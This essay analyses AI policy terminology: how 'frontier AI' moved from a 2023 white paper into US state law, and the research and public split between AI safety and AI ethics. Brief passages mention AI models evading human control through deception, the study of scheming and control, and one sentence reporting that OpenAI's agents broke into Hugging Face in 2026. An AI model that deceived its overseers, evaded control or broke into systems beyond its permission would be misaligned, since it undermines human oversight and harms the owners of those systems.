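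"Doomer" is harder for the people it describes to get rid of. They have tried other names for their position, such as "AI notkilleveryoneism", but they can't make their opponents drop a useful label. Their opponents don't depend on the word, because they have other labels. After Coxon resigned, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

A different word might not help much. Euronews published its guide in many languages, and each version still had two sides, whichever word it used. The German, Italian, Spanish, Polish and Hungarian versions kept "doomer", with local endings where needed. The French version used *alarmistes* and the Portuguese one used *céticos*, or sceptics, which is an odd name for people who think AI may become powerful enough to kill everyone.

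## "Frontier AI": from research papers to statute

The term "frontier model" entered California law in 2025, a little over two years after the policy paper it came from. Dated documents record most of the steps in between, so we can trace fairly well who took the term from whom.

### Frontier research

English speakers have long used "frontier" as an adjective for advanced research. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, cites a 1955 example about guided missiles. She searched news and academic databases for "frontier AI" and found it from about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article she found, by Chinese authors in 2019, was about medicine.

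In these examples "frontier" mostly describes an activity. Frontier AI was whatever people at the cutting edge were working on, and nobody had to decide whether a particular program belonged to it. The phrase was also fairly neutral and didn't suggest that the work was dangerous. Nerlich says little about the years between 2019 and 2023, so we can't tell from her account when AI companies began to call their own products frontier models.

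### A name for dangerous models

The meaning of "frontier AI" that reached governments comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper dated 6 July 2023. It defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make biological weapons and evading human control. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and most of the others worked at universities and policy organisations.

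The word "could" is important in this definition because it covers models whose abilities are not yet known. The paper did not consider the models then in use to be that dangerous, so the class may have had no members when it was defined. It called for safety tests to begin before anyone knew what a model could do, and it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify.

Anderljung and colleagues left programs with one narrow purpose out of their definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to identify more than 40,000 highly toxic candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The definition excludes that system because it isn't a foundation model, and Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit it better.

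The name doesn't quite fit the definition, as *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* pointed out. This 2023 guide was written for people who talk to governments about extreme risks, and was posted on an effective altruism forum. In ordinary English, the frontier moves as AI improves. Suppose a model that can help an amateur make a deadly virus is state of the art in 2027 and unremarkable by 2032. By the paper's definition, it is still a frontier model in 2032 because it is just as dangerous.

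Anderljung and colleagues rejected the rival term "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's draft AI Act already used it for a wider class of systems. They also admitted that their definition of "frontier AI" was too imprecise for a regulation. At this point, they could have replaced "frontier" just by using another word in their next paper.

### The companies and the British government

On 26 July, less than three weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Nerlich quotes its definition of frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition no longer included danger. Read literally, it also excludes every existing model, since none exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The companies presumably meant their best current models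 and the next ones.

The word was now a little harder to change because an organisation had it in its name. The companies also began using it in their own documents. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that adopted it.

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect what the team was working on. Its announcement said the new term described "highly capable foundation models, which could have dangerous capabilities", and went on to mention threats to public safety and global security. That sentence matches, almost word for word, one that Anderljung and two of his co-authors had published on 10 July in a blog post about their paper, so officials had copied a research centre's definition within about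 two months.

The government then used the term for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where it hoped to reach "a global consensus on the risks of Frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part, complained that ministers had let the industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked him for a source. Their exchange prompted Nerlich's search.

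Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the phrase, as the Chinese examples show. He was closer to the truth about the meaning that the British summit adopted, since OpenAI staff had helped write the paper it came from. But most of the researchers who wrote the paper didn't work for AI companies, and the companies' own definition left out the dangers that the summit was about.

That definition didn't last either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the government's definition from that year, in which frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Like the companies' definition, it compares systems with one another, and it includes "general-purpose", the European term that Anderljung and colleagues had avoided. Officials had already dropped "frontier" from the taskforce's name when it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

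### Into American law

The first American government definition covered much the same thing as "frontier AI" under another name. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". The order's definition, reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, lists three dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had listed the same three in July, along with disinformation, and had described the third in nearly the same words, "through means of deception and obfuscation". Whoever drafted the order had very probably read their paper and drawn on it.

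Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, which had "Frontier" in its title but called the models it regulated "covered models". A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which defines "frontier model". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado compares the laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model by the number of calculations a developer uses to train it. New York initially also required a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. In March 2026 it removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois has since enacted a matching definition in SB 315, and a bipartisan draft in the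 US House of Representatives also matches.

| Text | Its term | Which models it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | "Dual-use foundation model" | Models that are good at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", or that someone could easily modify to be; provisionally, for reporting, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| EU AI Act (2024) | "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" | Models with "high impact capabilities", judged against the most advanced models; the law presumes this above 10²⁵ calculations |
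| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Covered model" | In the final version, models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million, and some models that developers make by adapting them |
| California SB 53 (2025) | "Frontier model" | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
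| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | "Frontier model" | As in California |

The American statutes define "frontier" in a way that few people would guess. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ calculations in February 2025. By California's definition, then, no frontier models existed when governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. The research group Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models to pass that threshold by 2030, and it would be odd to say that all of them were at the frontier.

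To replace the word "frontier" now, California's legislature would have to amend SB 53, including its title. New York and Illinois would have to amend their laws too, or the same models would have different names in different states. Developers would then have to revise their filings under these laws. This would be tedious, but New York's amendment shows that a legislature can rewrite such a definition within a few months.

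### Another word in Brussels

The European Union was writing its AI Act during the same months. According to the forum guide, a draft circulating in 2023 defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that people could use for many applications it was not specifically designed for. The European Parliament had also proposed amendments that used the term "foundation model". The final Act, adopted in 2024, refers to "general-purpose AI models", with a higher tier for those that pose "systemic risk".

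The European law comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier" than the Californian one does, because, as Maldonado notes, it defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. A model trained in 2030 with slightly more than 10²⁶ calculations would be a frontier model under California's present definition, even if it were mediocre by then. In Europe, its developer could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. California's definition would also not cover a small model that matched the best ones but took few calculations to train, whereas the European Commission could still place it in the higher tier.

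The two laws can treat the same model differently because their definitions differ. In a statute, a defined term covers whatever its definition includes. If California's legislature replaced "frontier model" with "covered model" throughout SB 53 and changed nothing else, every company would have the same duties as before.

Officials used three different names for the models, but the dangers they addressed are also similar. Maldonado says that catastrophic risk in the American statutes means mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The EU's code of practice narrows "systemic risk", a broader-sounding term that might have included unemployment, to four kinds of incident: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the dangers in Biden's order, and manipulation is close to the disinformation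 in the 2023 paper.

The word "frontier" may have had an earlier and less visible effect on what legislators thought they were regulating. It covers only the most advanced models, so it suggests a law that exempts the rest. "General-purpose" describes how many things a model can do, which suggests basic duties for every model of that kind and extra ones for the riskiest, as in the European law. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms, Matthijs Maas argues that even apparently neutral definitions draw policymakers' attention to some features of AI and away from others. This is plausible here, but policy choices may instead have determined the wording. The British renamed their taskforce because they had already decided what to focus on, and Californian legislators who wanted a narrow law had good reason to choose a narrow term.

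Wording matters more directly when a law leaves a term undefined or defines it badly. Courts in many countries then rely on the term's ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intended. Maas cites the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. A frontier AI law could have a similar loophole for models just outside its definition, and lawmakers would need to fix the definition, not the name, to close it.

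### The case against the word

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that the term "frontier AI" is harmful and that people should reject it. A critic could object that the term has colonial associations, flatters companies, or focuses on future capability.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders made the colonial argument in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024). They note that Frederick Jackson Turner put the settlement of the West at the centre of American history in an 1893 essay. Since the 1980s, historians have shown how white settlers used the idea of a frontier as a polite excuse for taking what they wanted. Schneier and Sanders think AI companies have a similar excuse. They compare AI developers to gold miners in 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim what they found there. Developers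 train models on copyrighted work without settled legal permission, and Schneier and Sanders wrote in 2024 that they had so far faced no significant penalty.

The comparison would be just as apt if the companies called their models "advanced". The remedies that Schneier and Sanders propose, such as publicly run AI and fair pay for the workers who label data, don't depend on the word "frontier" either. To justify replacing it, they would need evidence that officials treat companies more leniently when they hear it. In American law, the word has so far been used to identify the models that face extra rules. Nerlich's Chinese examples also make it doubtful that the phrase began as an American boast.

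Still, American listeners do seem to associate "frontier" with the national myth of the pioneers. The forum guide reports that the word is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, and mentions John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. One person told the guide's author that the word made them think of colonialism. If the association with pioneers helps to sell a policy, people who know the colonial side of that history can reasonably object.

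The objection that "frontier" is flattering is stronger. A company that has to obey SB 53 can truthfully advertise that the state of California classes its product as a frontier model. Car safety rules don't describe the manufacturers they cover as pioneering. SB 1047 used the neutral term "covered model", which serves the same legal purpose. The guide also warned that the industry had settled on "frontier", so anyone who used it might seem more sympathetic to the companies than they were.

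Stilgoe said in 2023 that the risks on the summit's agenda were "mostly imaginary". That was a reasonable complaint about a definition based on what models could one day do, but it has become much less convincing since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Anderljung and colleagues had also written that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and that frontier rules would add to that work. Whether governments did both is a separate question, and changing the word "frontier" wouldn't settle it.

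### The case for it

The forum guide recommends "frontier AI" only for the most advanced models at a given time. Much policy work concerns those models, and no other common term refers to them so briefly. "Advanced AI" is more neutral, and the guide prefers it as a default, but speakers who use it have to explain how advanced they mean. "Superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people. The guide also warns that models behind the frontier can be dangerous and that more people will have access to them.

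Maas is more cautious. He distinguishes three ways to define a frontier model: by the computing power used to make it, by its rank among other models, and by the dangerous things it can do. Terms that refer to specific dangers can help the public understand the worry, and definitions based on those dangers don't change whenever someone releases a better model. Definitions by rank can stop people from getting used to rapid progress, but they have the serious flaw of excluding a model once better ones overtake it, even if it can still help someone build a weapon. For similar reasons, Elizabeth Seger and others proposed "highly capable foundation models" instead.

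Maas's discussion therefore supports one meaning of the term better than the term itself. So does *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that policy should concentrate on the frontier for now. Only a few firms build such models, so the state can monitor them without hiring many more people. Those firms' practices are likely to become the industry standard, and new capabilities tend to appear in their models first, when society is least prepared. These are good reasons to have a separate legal category for the leading models, but they would be just as strong if the category had a plainer name.

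### Should a frontier law cover discrimination?

Critics of the term "frontier AI" worry that it draws attention away from people harmed by simpler systems. For example, a benefits office that wrongly cuts off someone's payments may be using a simple program that no definition of frontier AI would include. Maldonado replies that frontier laws aren't meant to protect privacy or civil rights, because other laws do that. She cites Colorado's statute on automated decisions, California's rules on the same subject, and amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act. These apply to how people use a system, whereas frontier laws apply to how developers build one.

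Her argument is sound as far as the design of the laws goes. If a landlord rejects tenants because of their race, it makes no difference how many calculations went into the software. Adding discrimination to SB 53 would cover only landlords who use the largest models and miss the cheap scoring programs that do much of the damage. Maldonado also thinks the two kinds of law can refer to each other where they overlap, such as when an employer uses a frontier model to sort job applications.

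*Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025), a paper by consumer advocates, argues that legislators should write laws about particular technologies and harms instead of "AI", which it calls a marketing term. It proposes banning chatbots from acting as therapists and requiring developers to test decision systems for bias before selling them. A separate law for catastrophic risks could fit this approach, provided that legislators also pass laws covering the other harms.

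That condition is the weak point in Maldonado's case. She names only three states with rules on discrimination or automated decisions. A narrow frontier law does no harm to a tenant whose state also protects tenants from biased software, but legislators who pass only the frontier law may feel that they have dealt with AI. The word "frontier" could encourage this mistake, since a law about the frontier sounds like a law about the most important part of AI. But there is no study of whether legislators who pass one kind of law become less likely to pass the other.

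### How firmly is it fixed?

"Frontier AI" easily passes the first test for lock-in, since rival terms existed early. The British government itself had used "foundation model" for several months. The European draft used "general-purpose AI", and Biden's order and SB 1047 each had its own term.

Timing also seems to have mattered, as the second test requires. Anderljung and colleagues passed over "general-purpose AI" partly because European legislators were already using it. The rival federal term, "dual-use foundation model", lost its place when a new president revoked the order that contained it, for reasons other than the wording. Europe and the American states settled on different terms for similar models, which is some evidence that neither term was clearly better. Merit probably played a part too, because "frontier model" is much easier to say than "general-purpose AI model with systemic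 risk".

The evidence on the third test is better for "frontier AI" than for "existential risk" or p(doom). British officials copied a definition from researchers, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. Legislators may have cared more about giving companies the same rules in each state than about using the same term, but each new law still gives the next legislature another reason to use the term.

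On the fourth test the case for lock-in is weak. The word did survive Helfrich's objection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* each mention her criticism in a single sentence and keep using the term, perhaps out of disagreement with her or because readers were expected to look for the familiar phrase. Seger's alternative didn't displace it either. But these were a few academic proposals. The EU has managed well without the word, and no government or large organisation seems to have tried to replace it and failed.

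People have been more willing to change what the word means. Maldonado would keep the name "frontier" but wants Congress to have a federal standards centre write a new definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold for computing power. It includes leading models in specialised fields as well as general-purpose ones, along with agents and robots built on them. A leading protein-design model trained with little computing power could count as frontier AI under that definition, but not under California's law or the 2023 paper's definition.

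## The split between existential risk and present harms

Critics of the term "frontier AI" worry that legislators will regulate the largest models and overlook the harm done by cheap programs, such as one that rejects a tenant's application. This worry is part of an older dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, whose fields took shape in the mid-2010s. Both groups say they are protecting the public, but they seldom write papers together, and journalists and politicians have come to treat their subjects as competing concerns.

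### Two fields, one technology

AI safety began with concerns about machines that nobody had built. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast worries like theirs as five engineering problems. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates one of them, negative side effects.

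AI ethics grew out of tests on systems that organisations were already using. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, cites 2018 work that found unequal error rates in face-analysis programs, and 2019 work on a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the field centres on the experiences of the communities that AI affects.

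The two fields also publish differently. AI ethics has had two conferences of its own, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the newest safety work often appears in preprints and blog posts. Effective altruists paid for much of the safety research. Roytburg and Miller say the fields also have separate funding streams and university departments, though they don't measure either.

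Yet the subjects overlap. Researchers in both fields object that nobody can see why an AI system does what it does. An ethics researcher may want a bank's program to tell customers why it turned them down, while a safety researcher looks inside a language model for signs that it is deceiving people. The two groups use different methods and rarely cite each other.

### Near-term and long-term

By 2020 people were sorting this work into "near-term" and "long-term" research. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* described near-term issues as fairly well understood, with concrete examples, and long-term issues as ones much more advanced AI might cause far in the future. But it also counted lasting effects on international security, race relations and power as long-term. This blurs the distinction, because racial inequality is a central concern of people on the supposedly near-term side.

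*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were ambiguous and did not capture what researchers disagreed about. It proposed that researchers describe their work along four separate dimensions. Prunkl worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so the objection came from inside an institution associated with the long term.

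One dimension isn't enough, because how new a technology is doesn't determine when its effects occur. A police force that buys face recognition this year is using present technology, but if the purchase helps to keep a government in power for fifty years, the effect is long-term. A disaster caused by next year's most advanced model would involve new technology but have an almost immediate effect. The labels have also become less accurate, since Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is not a long-term concern.

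In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) tried to get the camps to cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same practical step for different reasons. For example, both camps might want outsiders to test a company's models, one to look for discrimination and the other for deception.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement has limits. It is a stopgap that can collapse when a new question exposes the underlying disagreement. If people draft it sloppily, it may simply become another set of broad AI principles with little effect on policy. It also depends on the premise that action is urgent, which some people would dispute.

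### The pause letter and the reply

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, according to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Timnit Gebru founded. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

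The letter addressed more than extinction. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced its text, which asked whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The letter added that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, a point that an AI ethics researcher could also have made.

The letter also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. According to Silva, Google fired Gebru over it. On 31 March the four researchers replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to identify synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*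 says that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

They also objected to the institute itself. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they called it "longtermist" and linked it with a future of space colonies and trillions of digital people. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute's funding added to the suspicion. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made the foundation its largest listed donor.

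Much of the dispute was about who or what causes the harm. Stopping development makes sense if the danger is a mind that its makers can't control. The reply recommended transparency, accountability and protection for workers, which are better remedies if the danger is a company's conduct. A six-month pause in training would have done nothing for someone wrongly refused a benefit by an existing program, while transparency about training data might do little to stop a model from behaving in ways its makers hadn't foreseen.

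The positions hardened over the next few months. In May more than 350 people (Goudarzi, 2023) signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which didn't mention present harms. In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

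Some people who worried about extinction were equally dismissive of present harms. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

### Three texts compared

The two camps also have a common opponent. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each camp with Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The comparison covers the future each text describes and its views on society, the role of science, and how much people can still change.

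| Text | The future it describes | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligent AI disempowers humanity or wipes it out | Governments, acting together | Build a global "off switch" and halt or strictly limit development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Growth and technology bring abundance | Entrepreneurs, through free markets | Build faster, with less regulation |
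| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology serves marginalised communities, who can also refuse it | Those communities, with researchers who pay them for their work | Share control of research, and don't build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each says that the future will go one way unless people adopt its remedy. This seems too broad, because every warning is a conditional forecast of this kind, including a doctor's statement that an infection will kill the patient without treatment. DAIR's text also says outright that people can refuse a technology, which is hard to reconcile with determinism.

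MIRI and DAIR both think there are systems that nobody should build, though for very different reasons. Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle, so the two camps are closer to each other than to him on whether a company should be free to build whatever it likes. But Oldenburg and Papyshev compare only one text from each group, so their study can't show how typical these views are. They also acknowledge that they did not trace how the ideas reach policymakers.

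### How far apart are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller measured the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and finally a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure if it had keywords from only one list, and as mixed if it had keywords from both, as 609 papers did. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers.

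In that network, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same side, far more than the roughly 50 percent expected if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the total because a collaboration across the divide counts against each group's percentage but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1 percent, were on one side.

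That calculation uses only two categories of author, but 51 percent of the 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning that their papers used keywords from both lists. If the calculation leaves these people out, it covers fewer than half of the authors, and if it assigns each of them to one side, many of them were less specialised than the headline figure suggests.

The people who connect safety and ethics researchers are mostly those with many co-authors in general. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains of co-authorship between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the same 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the chains. Most of the concentration would therefore exist without any split between the groups, because a few researchers in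 any large network collaborate with many others.

The split also looks less dramatic when measured by distance in the network. Chains of co-authorship connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. But they connect only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

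Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns without really addressing them, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other field's position. Only 1.48 percent of ethics papers made such attacks, though that was over four times the share of safety papers.

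Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on gender bias in hiring software counts as disengaged even though there is little reason to discuss loss of control in it. The low number of attacks is probably the more informative result. The angry exchanges of 2023 took place in open letters and newspapers, while most researchers kept to their own topics in their papers.

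### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The hypothesis that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, link it to a 2016 article in *Nature* about a "blind spot" in AI research. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested how the distraction might work, saying that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

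Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis in 2024 in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

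On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

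In the second study, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In the third study, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The p-value suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that sample. But the third study had no British participants, so it wasn't an exact repeat of the second.

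In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly more careful claim than their title. Their result is still good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

The study is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because by 2024 most participants had probably heard both kinds of warning many times. They also didn't have to choose between the two dangers, since they could rate both nine out of ten.

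### Budgets, laws and research papers

Officials and funders have limited time and money, so they have to choose which AI risks to address even if the public worries about all of them. The distraction hypothesis is therefore more plausible for them than for newspaper readers.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that power, private interests and geopolitical priorities help set the agenda of AI governance. They say that speculation about existential threats should not obscure documented harms to people and the planet. If they are right, a few influential people could change what governments work on without changing average opinion, and an experiment with headlines would not detect this.

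Others have described the damage from talk of extinction with more confidence than their evidence supports. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists misdirected resources, rules that favour the dominant firms, and a public that accepts present harms as necessary for survival. He calls these "direct, observable consequences" but doesn't measure how much such talk contributed to any of them.

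Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider the argument that talk of extinction fuels investment in AI, which distracts from present harms. Critics who make this argument would have to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment caused the distraction. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that rapid development then made people worry about extinction. They are less dismissive of a second version of the argument, in which technology executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. That could well distract from present harms, but critics would still have to show that the executives owe their influence to talk of extinction.

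Government policy offers some evidence on both sides. The British government built its 2023 summit around frontier AI, which critics complained about. But the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe that law as focused on present harms. The Act also has a tier for systemic risk, so one legislature addressed both. A critic could reply that the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before the extinction debate reached governments, and that a law begun in 2023 might have looked different.

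*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the British House of Lords' view that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. The paper adds that neither existential risk nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in poorer countries, and mentions the misinformation wars in Kenya.

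The clearest figures concern expert attention. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). They overtook ethics papers, which also rose, from 318 (4.6 percent) to 1,213 (6.0 percent). At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2 percent. Paper counts also can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety hadn't become so popular.

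The evidence is weakest on money. There seems to be no reliable comparison of what funders spend on the two fields, and even with totals, we would need to know what the donors would have funded otherwise. If an effective altruist gave money to AI safety that would otherwise have gone to work on pandemics or malaria, ethics researchers lost nothing. They would lose resources if a government agency moved staff from work on discrimination to work on loss of control. For institutions, then, the hypothesis is plausible but mostly untested.

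### The best case for each side

People can put present harms first and still accept that AI might cause extinction. When a health algorithm refers too few Black patients for care, there are people to compensate, a company or hospital to hold responsible, and a remedy that somebody can check. A regulator that can't handle cases like this probably won't handle superintelligence either. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors also argued that if the public thinks of AI as a dangerous mind, it will see the people who build it as experts who might control it, rather than hold them responsible for the products they have already sold.

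The case for putting extinction first is that nobody could compensate the victims or learn from the mistake. Most safety rules come from accidents, but people would have to prevent this one without having seen it happen. In 2020 the subject was also neglected, with about nine ethics papers for every safety paper in Silva's count. Tegmark's remark is a poor version of this argument, since an asteroid strike would make other issues irrelevant too. He also needs to show that the danger is fairly likely and that more work would reduce it.

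Each side can also fairly criticise the other's remedies. Roytburg and Miller report the engineers' complaint that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" doesn't tell anyone what to change in a model. Safety researchers, in turn, rarely study what happens to the people who use a model, because testing it against a benchmark is easier. Silva found that 93.8 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only about 1 percent on studies of people.

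### What should "AI safety" include?

Part of the dispute is about what counts as "safety". Ahmed thought the British summit defined it too narrowly, and Silva makes the same complaint about the safety policies that AI companies publish. Most of these policies require a company to act when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could escape control, but they set no such threshold for racial discrimination. Silva names two exceptions, the policies of the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere.

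Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study normally classed social bias in language models as ethics. The vocabulary of the 254 papers that focused on race is a better test, and only three of them described racial harm in the language of safety.

The boundary between safety and ethics research matters in practice. Some researchers found that filters for toxic language, which developers install to make models safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. They published this as ethics research, although the harm comes from a safety measure. A team that checks only whether its filter stops abuse will overlook it.

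There are reasons to keep the word narrow. A specialist in biological weapons may know nothing about housing discrimination. A company can more easily agree on a threshold for halting a release if the list of dangers is short. A field that covered every bad effect of AI would also need new names for its parts, and people would soon argue about the names.

But the ordinary meaning of "safe" is broader. Someone told that a model is safe will probably assume that it won't get them wrongly arrested. *Studying People to Study AI* traces both fields partly to safety engineering, which dealt with industrial accidents long before anyone applied the word to superintelligence. Even safety researchers publish little at conferences on the catastrophes that justify the narrow meaning. Silva counted only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Most of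 the rest were about understanding models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave, which could help either camp.

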